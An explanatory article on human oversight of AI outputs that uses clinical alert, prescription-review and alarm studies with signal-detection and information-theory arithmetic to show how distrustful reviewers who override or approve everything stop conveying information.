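# When distrustful reviewers stop providing meaningful oversight of AI

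## What is human oversight of an AI system meant to do?

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person watches what the system produces and can step in when it goes wrong. Hospitals, courts, social media companies and welfare agencies rely on it, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. The usual form is a *human in the loop*, someone who must review an output, or can overrule it, before or after it takes effect. Oversight protects people only if the reviewer's decisions depend on whether the output is right. A reviewer who distrusts the system, or resents having to use it, may stop deciding on that basis.

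Checking prescriptions is one example. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, gave two junior pharmacists a language model that compared prescriptions with the drugs' package inserts and flagged mismatches. The pharmacists could accept, revise or dismiss each warning, or add problems of their own. The model flagged 77 of 213 past prescriptions from a Chinese teaching hospital. Senior pharmacists, who judged all 213 without seeing the model's output, found real faults in 62 of the 77, mostly drugs that did not suit the diagnosis. The other 15 warnings were false alarms. The junior pharmacists dismissed 10 of the false alarms, accepted 5, and wrongly dismissed one real warning. Pharmacists working alone were correct on 82.6% of the prescriptions, the model alone on 93%, and pharmacists working with the model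 on 97.2%.

The pharmacists were more accurate than the model because ten of the eleven warnings they dismissed were wrong. If they had accepted all 77 warnings and added nothing, they would have only matched the model's 93% accuracy. Accuracy would have dropped to about 71% if they had dismissed every warning and looked no further, because they would have passed all 62 faulty prescriptions. The test was small and used old prescriptions. The reviewers had only a year or two of experience, and they were an easy case for oversight because they were willing to work with the tool, telling the researchers afterwards that they would happily use it in routine work.

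### Three aims, each harder than the last

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. The paper's test of oversight is whether it makes harms less likely and less severe. Its framework grew out of a 2025 meeting of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers in Germany, described in *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues). The framework sets out three ways a person can reduce harm.

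The least demanding purpose is *handover*, in which the person takes over when the system fails or meets a case it can't handle. She has to know enough about the situation to do so safely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recalls an irony that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skills fade, and the less prepared she is when she has to take over. A reviewer who has always ignored the system is well placed to take over, since she never stopped doing the work herself.

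The next aim is *error detection*, which means spotting an inadequate output and deciding whether to override it. Gaube and colleagues give the example of software that scores head scans for signs of bleeding. A radiologist looks at the scan, concludes that the score is wrong and changes the report. Her success depends on how visible the error is, whether she can recognise it and what she can do about it. Error detection is not enough by itself, because a radiologist who rejected every score would also reject all the wrong ones.

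*Synergy* fills this gap by requiring the reviewer to intervene on wrong outputs and leave right ones alone, well enough that person and system together do better than either would alone. A needless override now counts as a failure, because human intervention has its own risks. The pharmacists met this standard, but a reviewer who treats all outputs alike cannot meet it.

A reviewer's decisions can also matter beyond a single case. In the same framework, the radiologist who keeps correcting one kind of error can report the pattern to the people who maintain the software. They may then retrain it, and the hospital may restrict its use to certain patients, but both rely on her corrections to reflect real errors.

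### What the reviewer must have

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) also start from the reduction of risk. They hold that oversight is effective if and only if the person overseeing the system meets four conditions.

The first is *causal power*, the person's ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button gives her only what they call a "pseudo-option", and so does a workplace that ignores her objections by default. The second is *epistemic access*, sufficient knowledge of the decision she faces. She must know that a risk exists and which action would reduce it, but she need not know everything. The third is *self-control*, the ability to decide on any available course of action and follow through. Someone watching a fleet of driverless cars, a job too dull for any normal person to keep her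 mind on, lacks self-control in this sense even with a working button and good information.

The last condition is *fitting intentions*. The person must want to reduce the risks while giving proper weight to the interests of users and others. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees a university's admissions software and overwrites its output whenever it ranks people of colour highly. Even if he has full power, knowledge and self-control, his oversight is worthless.

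Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible, and they summarize their account as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions." It follows that a spiteful reviewer is morally responsible for the errors she lets through, but a reviewer whose stop button doesn't work is not. The account is conceptual and doesn't specify how much of each condition is enough. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and deliberately keep their terms vague so that they apply to both a factory robot and a hiring tool.

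Two of their examples are directly relevant to reviewers who have become disillusioned with a system. In a badly designed job, people may deliberately overwrite outputs to feel "needed". And a reviewer who must file a report after every override may leave an output she believes is wrong unchanged, if she expects to have no good explanation for the report. Reviewers' intentions have gone wrong in both cases, leading to needless overrides in the first and too few in the second. Both problems stem from how an employer sets up the work. The European Union's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2026), likewise holds that the effectiveness of oversight depends heavily on its design and on how organisations carry it out.

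### Trust, distrust and resentment

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual has something to lose. Lee and See distinguish this attitude from reliance, a behavior that trust guides but does not fully determine. An operator may trust a machine but not use it because she has no time to switch it on. Similarly, a reviewer may distrust a system and still keep approving its outputs.

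*Calibrated trust* is trust that matches how often the system is right in the case at hand. Liu and colleagues found ten statements in their model's output that contradicted the package inserts or clinical guidance, and eight of those concerned interactions between drugs. A single level of trust in all the tool's warnings would therefore be wrong for some of them, and a well-calibrated pharmacist would rely more on its dosage warnings than on its interaction warnings.

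*Distrust* is a reviewer's belief that the system is often wrong or does not serve the purpose it should. Writers disagree over whether this is a fault. Lee and See use the word for trust that falls short of what the automation can do, which makes distrust a mistake by definition. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) take the better view that distrust is warranted when a system performs badly, and that a reviewer without it would be in error. They also doubt that distrust is just low trust. In their online experiment, 1,485 people watched trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems at work and rated them on a standard twelve-item questionnaire. Treating trust and distrust as two separate factors fitted the answers better than placing them on a single scale. Because the participants only watched and rated the systems, the result is weak evidence of how a distrustful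 reviewer handles a queue of cases.

*Resentment* is hostility to having the system imposed, whatever its accuracy. Good evidence that an alert is nearly always right gives a distrustful nurse a reason to reconsider, but it doesn't address the grievance of a nurse who resents that management brought the software in over her objections. Research on workplaces has found many cases of resentment. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) reports that workers under algorithmic management often experience the systems as restrictive and find ways to resist or work around them. Some warehouse workers subvert the metrics while appearing to comply.

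Distrust and resentment occur together in real people. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists both distrust after past errors and an existing discomfort with automation among the causes of relying too little on a machine. Scharowski and colleagues cite theorists who tie distrust to fear and cynicism. A questionnaire that detects "distrust" on a ward may well be detecting some resentment too.

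*Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, works in the opposite direction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes two effects, which researchers have observed in settings such as aviation. People overlook a problem because the system failed to flag it, or they act on its wrong advice. Much of the research on failed oversight concerns this bias, with good reason, but approving a bad output does not show that the reviewer believed it.

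### Overriding everything, approving everything

To *override* is to decide against the system's output. What that involves depends on the kind of output.

An alert usually interrupts a choice the clinician has already made, so overriding it means carrying on as planned. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, a study of an emergency department, counted most kinds of alert as overridden if the physician completed the order unchanged, and a drug-interaction alert if the physician ordered both drugs. Overriding a recommendation means departing from it in a particular direction, as when a judge is harsher or more lenient than a risk score suggests. Overriding a label means replacing the machine's answer with the reviewer's own, as when a content moderator changes "hate speech" to "allowed". Dismissing an alert is often the easiest way to get on with the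 job, whereas correcting a label takes more effort than leaving it. An override rate of 90% in a hospital therefore measures something different from a rate of 5% in a moderation team.

Overriding an alert does not always mean rejecting it. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review, lists "will monitor as recommended" as an acceptable reason for an override. A doctor who gives this reason has taken the warning seriously but still prescribed the drug.

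*Blanket override* means overriding nearly all of a system's outputs, and *rubber-stamping* means approving nearly all of them, in both cases whether or not the outputs are right. A high rate of overrides or approvals isn't enough to show either, because those decisions can be correct. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues, 2022) reports 38,409 alerts about very severe drug interactions over two years at a large hospital in Leuven, Belgium. Doctors overrode 88.2% of them. Hospital pharmacists checked 14,320 of the overrides and saw no need to act on 96.8%. Much of the problem was that the software raised an alert whenever a doctor prescribed two interacting drugs within a week of each other, even if the patient never took them together. For example, doctors who switched a patient from one blood thinner to another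 kept getting the alert and typing that there was "no concurrent therapy".

They were usually right. But in 88 of the cases that the pharmacists checked, the doctor had given the same reason when the patient was in fact on both drugs and at high risk of major bleeding. Those entries were worded no differently from the thousands of correct ones, so the pharmacists found them only by looking at what the patient was taking.

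Records of approval have the same weakness. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) summarises Ben Green's 2022 argument that policies requiring people to oversee government algorithms function in practice as rubber stamps. Mitchell and colleagues describe a newer version of this problem, known as "approval fatigue", among users of AI agents, which are programs that carry out many steps of a task by themselves. The agents ask for permission so often that users stop paying close attention to what they are approving, but the log still shows their consent at each step.

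*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that staff in two Saudi hospitals selected no reason for 37.7% of the alerts they overrode, about 1.6 million of them. Staff rarely typed a reason, and 68% of the reasons they did type were nonsense such as "CCCC". Nobody can tell from these entries whether the decisions were good, because a doctor in a hurry can correctly dismiss a useless alert and still type nonsense.

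Distrustful reviewers who override every output have something in common with reviewers who approve every output: neither group's decisions depend on whether the output is right. The immediate effects differ, since blanket override discards the system's good outputs and rubber-stamping lets its bad ones through. But if someone had shuffled the 77 prescription warnings at random among the 213 prescriptions, a pharmacist who dismissed or accepted every warning would have continued to do so without noticing. In either case, the hospital would have had a complete record of human decisions. It would have needed some independent knowledge of which outputs were right to distinguish that record from one produced by good oversight.

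The damage can also spread beyond the individual case. Liu and colleagues propose feeding pharmacists' accept-or-reject decisions back into their tool to improve it over time. That might work with the two reviewers they had, but a pharmacist who dismissed every warning would train the tool to stop giving the correct ones.

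## How can you tell whether a reviewer's decisions carry information?

The *catch rate* is the share of a system's wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides, and the *false-override rate* is the share of correct outputs that she overrides. The junior pharmacists in the Chinese hospital dismissed 10 of 15 false alarms, a catch rate of 67%, and 1 of 62 real warnings, a false-override rate of 1.6%.

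The gap between these rates, 65 percentage points, measures how strongly the pharmacists' decisions depended on whether a warning was right. Perfect judgement would have produced a gap of 100 points. Dismissing all 77 warnings, or none of them, would have produced a gap of zero, and tossing a coin for each would have produced zero on average. Oversight is informative when the gap is above zero. A gap below zero means the reviewer overrides right outputs more often than wrong ones and would do better if she reversed all her decisions.

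The share of errors a reviewer catches means little unless we also know how often they override correct decisions. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10 that was always three points too high or too low. A list beside the exercise showed which answers were correct. When the mark was too low, teachers who thought an AI had given it ended up 1.6 points from the fair grade on average, against 1.4 for teachers who thought a colleague had. This is good evidence about how teachers correct wrong marks, but no teacher saw a fair mark, so the experiment can't show whether those who corrected the most would also have changed fair marks.

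### Four reviewers, one queue

Suppose an AI system answers 1,000 yes/no questions and gets 100 of them wrong. To override an answer is to switch it, which corrects a wrong answer and spoils a right one. Four reviewers each work through the whole queue:

- A overrides 2% of the answers, whether or not they are right.
- B overrides 90% of them, whether or not they are right.
- C overrides 70% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones.
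- D overrides 11.5% of the answers, picked at random.

The number of errors left at the end is

final errors = wrong outputs × (1 − catch rate) + right outputs × false-override rate

C misses 30 wrong answers and spoils 45 right ones, which leaves 75 errors. The table gives the results for all four reviewers, with averages for those who ignore whether the answer is right.

| Reviewer | Wrong answers overridden (of 100) | Right answers overridden (of 900) | Override rate | Final errors | Chance that an overridden answer was wrong |
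|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 18 | 2% | 116 | 10% |
| B | 90 | 810 | 90% | 820 | 10% |
| C | 70 | 45 | 11.5% | 75 | 61% |
| D | 11.5 | 103.5 | 11.5% | 192 | 10% |

Only C leaves fewer errors than the 100 the AI makes by itself. A, which is close to a rubber stamp, and B, a blanket overrider, both make things worse. C and D have the same override rate, so a manager who tracked only that rate couldn't tell them apart, although D leaves more than twice as many errors. Setting a target rate wouldn't help, because D can hit any target.

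The last column comes from Bayes' rule. If *p* is the share of outputs that are wrong, then

P(wrong | override) = *p* × catch rate ÷ [*p* × catch rate + (1 − *p*) × false-override rate]

For C this is 70 ÷ 115, or 61%. For A, B and D the two rates are equal and cancel out, leaving *p*, 10%. An answer that B has overridden is therefore no more likely to be wrong than any other. C's approvals are informative too, since only 30 of the 885 answers she approves, about 3%, are wrong.

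This probability has to be compared with *p*. At the Leuven hospital, pharmacists saw no need to act on 96.8% of the overridden alerts they checked. Doctors who overrode alerts at random would have done equally well if about 97% of all the alerts had needed no action, so this figure alone doesn't establish good judgement. Checking a sample of the alerts that doctors accepted would help to show whether they did better than chance.

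### Informative oversight can still do harm

With yes/no outputs, each override either removes an error or adds one, so a reviewer reduces the total only if more than half of her overrides fall on wrong outputs. When the AI is wrong 10% of the time, she must override wrong outputs at more than nine times the rate she overrides right ones. A reviewer who overrode 60% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the right ones would clearly be informative, since the two rates differ by 50 percentage points. Yet over 1,000 outputs she would leave 130 errors, compared with 100 from the AI alone.

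Improving the AI makes this harder. If it got only 10 answers in 1,000 wrong and C kept her old habits, she would catch 7 errors and introduce about 50. She would still tell right answers from wrong ones as well as before, but she would override too readily for a system that good.

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports such a loss in an experiment with 48 physicians and final-year medical students. The participants classified recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI's recommendations. While the AI was right 90% of the time, they were right only 81% of the time. They must therefore have rejected correct recommendations in at least 9% of cases, and in more if they caught any of the AI's errors.

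The researchers then made the AI progressively worse, until every recommendation was wrong. In that last block, the participants' accuracy was the same as their catch rate, 58%. They did far better than an AI that was always wrong, but worse than participants did when they judged the same recordings before seeing its advice. Schlicker and colleagues offer two possible standards for successful oversight, either that person and AI together do better than the AI alone, or that they do no worse than people without it. A hospital needs to choose one before it runs a test, because the same reviewers can pass one and fail the other.

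### Sensitivity and response bias

Signal detection theory describes how people distinguish signals from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to oversight by treating an error in the AI's output as the signal. The theory separates a reviewer's *sensitivity*, which is how well she can detect errors, from her *response bias*, which is her tendency to report an error given the evidence she perceives.

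In the standard model, every output gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that it is wrong, such as an odd dose or a score that doesn't fit the scan. Wrong outputs tend to give more of this evidence than right ones. The amounts of evidence for right and wrong outputs form two bell curves of equal width that partly overlap. The reviewer sets a threshold and overrides any output with more evidence against it than that.

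Her sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. Her response bias, written *c*, is the position of her threshold relative to the midpoint between them. Both follow from the two rates:

*d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false-override rate)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(catch rate) + *z*(false-override rate)]

The function *z* turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(70%) is 0.524 and *z*(5%) is −1.645. Reviewer C has a *d′* of 2.17 and a *c* of 0.56. The positive *c* means she needs fairly strong evidence before she overrides. Reviewers A, B and D all have a *d′* of zero, which *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes as an inability to distinguish signal from noise. They differ only in *c*, which is 2.05 for A, 1.20 for D and −1.28 for B, who overrides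 on almost no evidence.

The formulas break down when a rate is 0% or 100%, because *z* is then infinite. The pharmacists were one dismissed warning away from such a rate. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total, as *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) did when testing whether people could tell AI teammates from human ones. No wrongly dismissed warnings out of 62 would then count as 0.5 out of 63, or 0.8%. Blanket overriders and rubber-stampers routinely produce these extreme rates, so estimates of their sensitivity depend heavily on a handful of cases.

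Distrust is easier to understand if we separate a reviewer's skill from her readiness to override. In the framework that Gaube and colleagues propose, overseers gather evidence until they have enough to justify intervening. How they judge that evidence depends on their prior beliefs and on how much harm or trouble they expect from errors and interventions. A reviewer who believes the system is often wrong will need less evidence to override it, while one who has to file a report after every override will need more. Either could still be as good as ever at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

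If the threshold moves far enough, however, that skill becomes useless. Suppose C comes to distrust the system so much that she overrides 98% of its right answers, while her *d′* stays at 2.17. She now catches nearly all 100 errors but creates 882 new ones. Only about 10% of the answers she overrides were wrong, almost the same as for B, who has no skill.

### Where the threshold should be

The best threshold depends on how common errors are and what each kind of mistake costs. In signal detection theory, the reviewer should override when her evidence favours "wrong" over "right" by more than this ratio:

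[(1 − *p*) ÷ *p*] × [cost of a needless override ÷ cost of a missed error]

When 10% of answers are wrong and both kinds of error are equally bad, the ratio is 9, so C overrides slightly too often. If she raised *c* from 0.56 to about 1.0, she would catch only 53% of the wrong answers, but her false-override rate would fall to 1.8% and her total errors would drop from 75 to about 63. If a missed error were nine times as bad as a needless override, the ratio would be 1 and she should override more often, rejecting 86% of the wrong answers and 14% of the right ones. A high override rate may therefore be sensible for a reviewer who can tell right answers from wrong ones and works where missed errors are much worse than needless overrides.

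Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, used the same approach to measure how people respond to AI advice. They reanalysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting fake videos and predicting rearrests. They looked at cases in which a person's own judgement conflicted with the AI's. People kept their own answer in 80% of these conflicts when the AI was wrong, and in 66% when it was right. Treated as a catch rate and a false-override rate, these averages give a *d′* of only about 0.4. (Berger and colleagues count accepting right advice as a hit, so their *c* has the opposite sign to the one used here.)

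People in these studies were poor at recognising bad advice, and they also leaned towards rejecting advice in general. When detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was 87% accurate and people alone were 51% accurate, barely better than chance, yet they took too little of its advice. Distrust could explain this, but so could people's confidence in their first answer, and we can't tell which from the two rates.

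The rates also depend on which cases are counted. Berger and colleagues assume that reviewers never reject advice they already agree with. If those agreements are included, the study's averages imply a catch rate of roughly 45% and a false-override rate of roughly 18%. Anyone comparing two studies of oversight should check whether each counted the whole queue or only the disagreements.

Accuracy alone can hide a shift in a reviewer's decision threshold. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone, and others had various kinds of help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. People who received the AI's recommendations were more willing to say that the theme was present, and their threshold, *c*, was 0.19 to 0.34 lower than that of people working alone. Their accuracy and sensitivity did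 not differ significantly from those of people working alone, but they made a different mix of false alarms and misses. Benk and Miller measured judgements about the puzzles, not overrides, so the study is only indirect evidence about oversight, but it is a good reason to report the two kinds of error separately.

### Counting the information in bits

Information theory offers a single figure for how much a reviewer's decisions reveal. It starts from *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Before anyone reviews an output, the uncertainty about whether it is wrong is

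H(W) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

When 10% of outputs are wrong, this comes to 0.47 bits. *Mutual information* is the amount by which this uncertainty falls, on average, once the reviewer's decision D is known:

I(W; D) = H(W) − H(W | D)

When C overrides an answer, there is a 61% chance that it was wrong, which leaves 0.97 bits of uncertainty. When she approves one, the chance is 3.4% and the uncertainty is 0.21 bits. She overrides 11.5% of the answers and approves 88.5%, so the weighted average is 0.30 bits. The uncertainty was 0.47 bits before she decided, so her decisions carry 0.17 bits of information, or 36% of the possible maximum. This gain comes from her approvals. Her overrides increase the uncertainty, because a 61% chance is close to even.

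The decisions of A, B and D carry no information. Those of the version of C who overrides 98% of the right answers carry about 0.003 bits, although her *d′* is unchanged. Sensitivity measures how well she could sort the outputs, but an organisation that relies on her decisions should care more about mutual information, which measures how much of that sorting the decisions convey.

Mutual information doesn't show whether a reviewer's decisions are right or wrong. A reviewer who overrode all 900 right answers and approved all 100 wrong ones would score the full 0.47 bits while getting every decision wrong. The gap between the catch rate and the false-override rate does show this, since it would be −100 points.

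Information about errors is also easily confused with influence over outcomes. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) uses the same mathematics to measure a person's causal responsibility for what a partly automated system does, with autonomous weapons as its main example. The measure is the share of uncertainty about the final action that remains once the machine's output is known. A score of 0 means that the machine's output fully determines the action, and 1 means that the action is independent of it.

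C and D would tie on this measure. Both change 11.5% of the answers, so each would score about 0.51 if half of the AI's answers were "yes" and overrides fell evenly on "yes" and "no" answers alike. Douer and Meyer assume a rational operator who tries to get the best results, which excludes someone like D. But an employer who used the measure to show that its reviewers were exercising meaningful control would have to consider reviewers like D, because random overrides raise the score as well as careful ones do.

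### When the truth is missing or disputed

All of these calculations require someone to know which outputs were wrong, and often nobody does. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail never finds out whether the defendant would have returned to court. Researchers can partly correct for such missing outcomes, but only by making extra assumptions. A hospital can ask senior staff to re-examine a sample of cases or add outputs with known errors to the queue, but the samples tend to be small either way. The pharmacists faced only 15 false alarms, so three more or fewer correct dismissals would have changed their catch rate by 20 points.

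Many outputs are also more complicated than a yes or no. A teacher who raised a mark from 5 to 6 when the work deserved 8 overrode a wrong output, but the new mark was still wrong. Goulas and colleagues therefore measured how far each teacher's final mark was from the fair one.

People may also disagree about what counts as an error. Langer, Baum and Schlicker count unfair outputs as errors, and point out that this requires choosing a standard of fairness first. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, add that no system can satisfy every definition of fairness at once. Suppose a loan officer overrides rejections so that two groups of applicants have equal approval rates. An auditor who wanted equal approval rates would credit her with catching errors, while one who cared only about whether borrowers repay might count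 the same decisions as false overrides.

Douer and Meyer note that operators and designers can attach different values to the same outcomes, and so set different thresholds. An operator who thinks that hitting a civilian is far worse than the designers assumed will refuse some targets that the software recommends, even if she accepts its estimate of how likely each one is to be genuine. If a refused target turns out to have been genuine, the formulas count a false override, just as they would if she had misjudged the target or refused it out of resentment. Asking her how likely she thought the target was to be genuine, separately from her decision, would help show whether she made a different prediction or had a different goal.

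## Why does distrust lead some people to override everything and others to approve everything?

A reviewer's decision to override or approve depends on her distrust of the AI, how each kind of mistake would affect her, and whether she can find out which outputs are wrong. Psychologists have studied this choice for decades using alarms, which are among the simplest machine outputs for a person to judge.

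### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes *compliance*, which is acting on a warning system's alarm, from *reliance*, which is staying passive when there is no alarm. Meyer's example is a cockpit warning about ice in the carburettor, which can make the engine fail. A compliant pilot deals with the ice when the warning comes on, and a pilot who relies on the system doesn't worry about ice while the warning is off.

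Compliance should depend on the share of alarms that are correct (the *positive predictive value*), and reliance on the share of silences that are correct (the *negative predictive value*). Both values depend on how common the hazard is, as well as on the device. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, simulated a factory alarm that went off for 80% of faulty products and 40% of sound ones. When 5% of the products were faulty, only 10% of the alarms were correct, but 98% of the silences were. When 81% were faulty, 90% of the alarms were correct, but only 41% of the silences were. An operator who moved between these two factories would have good reason to change her behaviour, even though the detector was the same.

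The two responses may not be fully independent. Wiczorek and Meyer (2016), in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, cite experiments in which frequent false alarms made people less willing to trust both alarms and silence, while missed hazards affected only their trust in silence. The terms for these two responses describe behaviour, and *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* (2016) points out that researchers use them partly to avoid guessing at trust.

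### The cry-wolf effect

Designers usually set alarms to go off at the slightest irregularity so that they miss as few critical events as possible. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (2019) describes the usual result: most alarms are false, so operators lose trust and respond more slowly or not at all. Psychologists call this the *cry-wolf effect*.

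Ignoring alarms can improve performance. In the experiments in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), student pilots kept a cursor on target, a stand-in for flying, while watching a display for possible collisions. When the researchers made the alerts more prone to false alarms, the pilots complied with them less, did better at the flying task, and detected possible collisions more accurately.

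In *Human Probability Matching Behavior in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 undergraduates a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, which is called *probability matching*. The rest responded to all the alarms or to none. Bliss (1993) reported in his dissertation, *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, that the importance of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task also had modest effects on response rates.

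Matching, or responding to alarms at the rate they are true, makes little sense if a person can't tell true alarms from false ones, even though it looks like a sensible compromise. Suppose 30% of alarms are true. Someone who ignores them all is right 70% of the time. Someone who responds to a random 30% is right about 30% of the true alarms and 70% of the false ones, or 58% overall.

The all-or-nothing minority was closer to the rational strategy. If missing a hazard is as bad as responding needlessly, a person with no other evidence should respond to every alarm when more than half are true and to none when fewer than half are. If only 30% are true, she should still respond to all of them when a missed hazard is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a needless response.

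False alarms don't always explain why people ignore warnings. In a driving experiment reported in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026), participants ignored warning sounds of both high and low reliability. The paper also cites simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally often despite different false-alarm rates.

### What changes when people can check

Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments to see how people respond to alarms of different reliability, with and without a way of checking them. In the first, 56 students played operators in a chemical plant. They did arithmetic to order supplies while containers went by, about six a minute. A red light meant the alarm system had classified a container as faulty, and the student had five seconds to send it for rework or let it pass. Depending on the group, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were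 true. The students practised with feedback, and the researchers then told them exactly how reliable the system was. Students lost two points for either kind of mistake.

Thirty-five of the students had alarms that were true no more than half the time. By the second round, 16 of them were ignoring more than 90% of the alarms, 3 were responding to nearly all, and 16 fell in between. Of the 21 students with more reliable alarms, 16 responded to nearly all. Averaging these very different behaviors gave group response rates that rose with the reliability of the alarms, which looked like probability matching.

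Of the 56 students, 35 went to one extreme or the other, compared with about 10% in the experiment by Bliss and colleagues. The range of true-alarm rates may explain part of the difference. When only 10% of alarms are true, a student who matches that rate will ignore about nine in ten, which is hard to distinguish from ignoring them all. But some students went to an extreme even when half the alarms were true, though most in that group did not.

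The 35 students with the less reliable alarms all trusted the green light almost completely. Those who also distrusted the red light and ignored it therefore let nearly every container through, and had in effect stopped inspecting the product. The groups with less reliable alarms also completed more supply orders than the others, which suggests that they spent the time they saved on those orders.

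The students couldn't have picked out the true alarms much more accurately, because all they knew about a container was the colour of the light. Manzey and colleagues conclude that if most alarms are true and nobody can check them, a person in the loop isn't really needed. If missing a hazard would be far worse than responding to a false alarm, they recommend requiring operators to respond to every alarm, as airlines usually do with collision warnings.

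In the second experiment, 80 new students could check a container by pressing a button. This brought up an image that always showed whether the product was sound, but each check took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't work on their orders. Checking became the most common response to alarms except when 90% of them were true. When 10% or 30% of alarms were true, nobody ignored nearly all of them, and only two people ignored more than half.

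The cry-wolf effect had almost disappeared, although the alarms were no better and the students knew it. They made the right decision on 98% of alarms when only 10% were true, but on 87% when 90% were true, because students with reliable alarms often acted without checking. Taking more care meant that students got less of their other work done. Those whose alarms were at most half true completed about 61 orders on average, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

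In the third experiment, with 60 students, a check took about 14 seconds instead of eight. People checked slightly less, but only three ignored more than 80% of their alarms. The fourth experiment, also with 60 students, added another task. The group whose alarms were 10% true now ignored most of them, and 3 of its 12 members ignored more than 90%. Checking remained the most common response when 30% or 50% of the alarms were true. The extra task therefore seems to have reduced checking more than the slower check did, although adding about six seconds is a mild test of how much effort people will tolerate.

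People also checked more when 30% of alarms were true than when 70% were. Without checking, they would have been wrong 30% of the time whether they ignored the less reliable alarms or obeyed the more reliable ones, and the penalty was the same. But they seemed more worried about missing a fault than about reworking a good container, perhaps because they were imagining a real chemical plant.

These were students in a simulation, with a check that was always right and an alarm they could answer with a few clicks. Responding to a real alarm can take much more work. There is also some evidence from the field. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar data around 497 alerts that warned controllers of aircraft getting too close. Although 47% were false, controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more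 likely to ignore true ones or respond late. Controllers had often acted before the alert came. A likely reason is that they are already watching the traffic, so judging an alert takes little extra effort.

### An illustrative decision model

Chancey, Bliss and colleagues (2017) propose in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* that trust explains how people respond to false alarms only when they have a clear choice and something at risk. A small model with invented numbers can illustrate how the same distrust leads to different choices when the risks differ.

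A reviewer believes that a share *p* of a system's outputs is wrong, but can't tell which ones without checking. A check always gives her the right answer, and she then overrides the output if it is wrong. Her expected cost per output is:

approve unchecked = *p* × *La*

override unchecked = (1 − *p*) × *Lo* + *e*

check first = *k* + *p* × *e*

Here *La* is her loss from approving a wrong output, and *Lo* is her loss from overriding a right one. The effort or penalty attached to any override is *e*, and the effort of checking is *k*. All four measure consequences for her, which may be very different from the consequences for the patient, the applicant or her employer.

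Suppose three reviewers believe that half the outputs are wrong (*p* = 0.5), and that overriding a right output carries a penalty of 2 for each of them. The first is a doctor who would be blamed for following bad advice but can dismiss advice with a click. The second is a caseworker who hears little about the errors she approves but has to justify every override to her manager. The third is a pharmacist in the same position as the doctor, except that she can check an output more quickly.

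| Reviewer | *La* | *e* | *k* | Approve unchecked | Override unchecked | Check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 10 | 0 | 1.5 | 5 | **1** | 1.5 |
| Caseworker | 2 | 5 | 1.5 | **1** | 6 | 4 |
| Pharmacist | 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | **0.5** |

The doctor overrides everything, the caseworker approves everything, and the pharmacist checks the outputs. Only the pharmacist's decisions help an employer identify which outputs were wrong. All three could still give the same answers on a questionnaire about trust.

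Checking is the cheapest choice only when it beats both alternatives, which means that

*k* < *p* × (*La* − *e*) and *k* < (1 − *p*) × (*Lo* + *e*)

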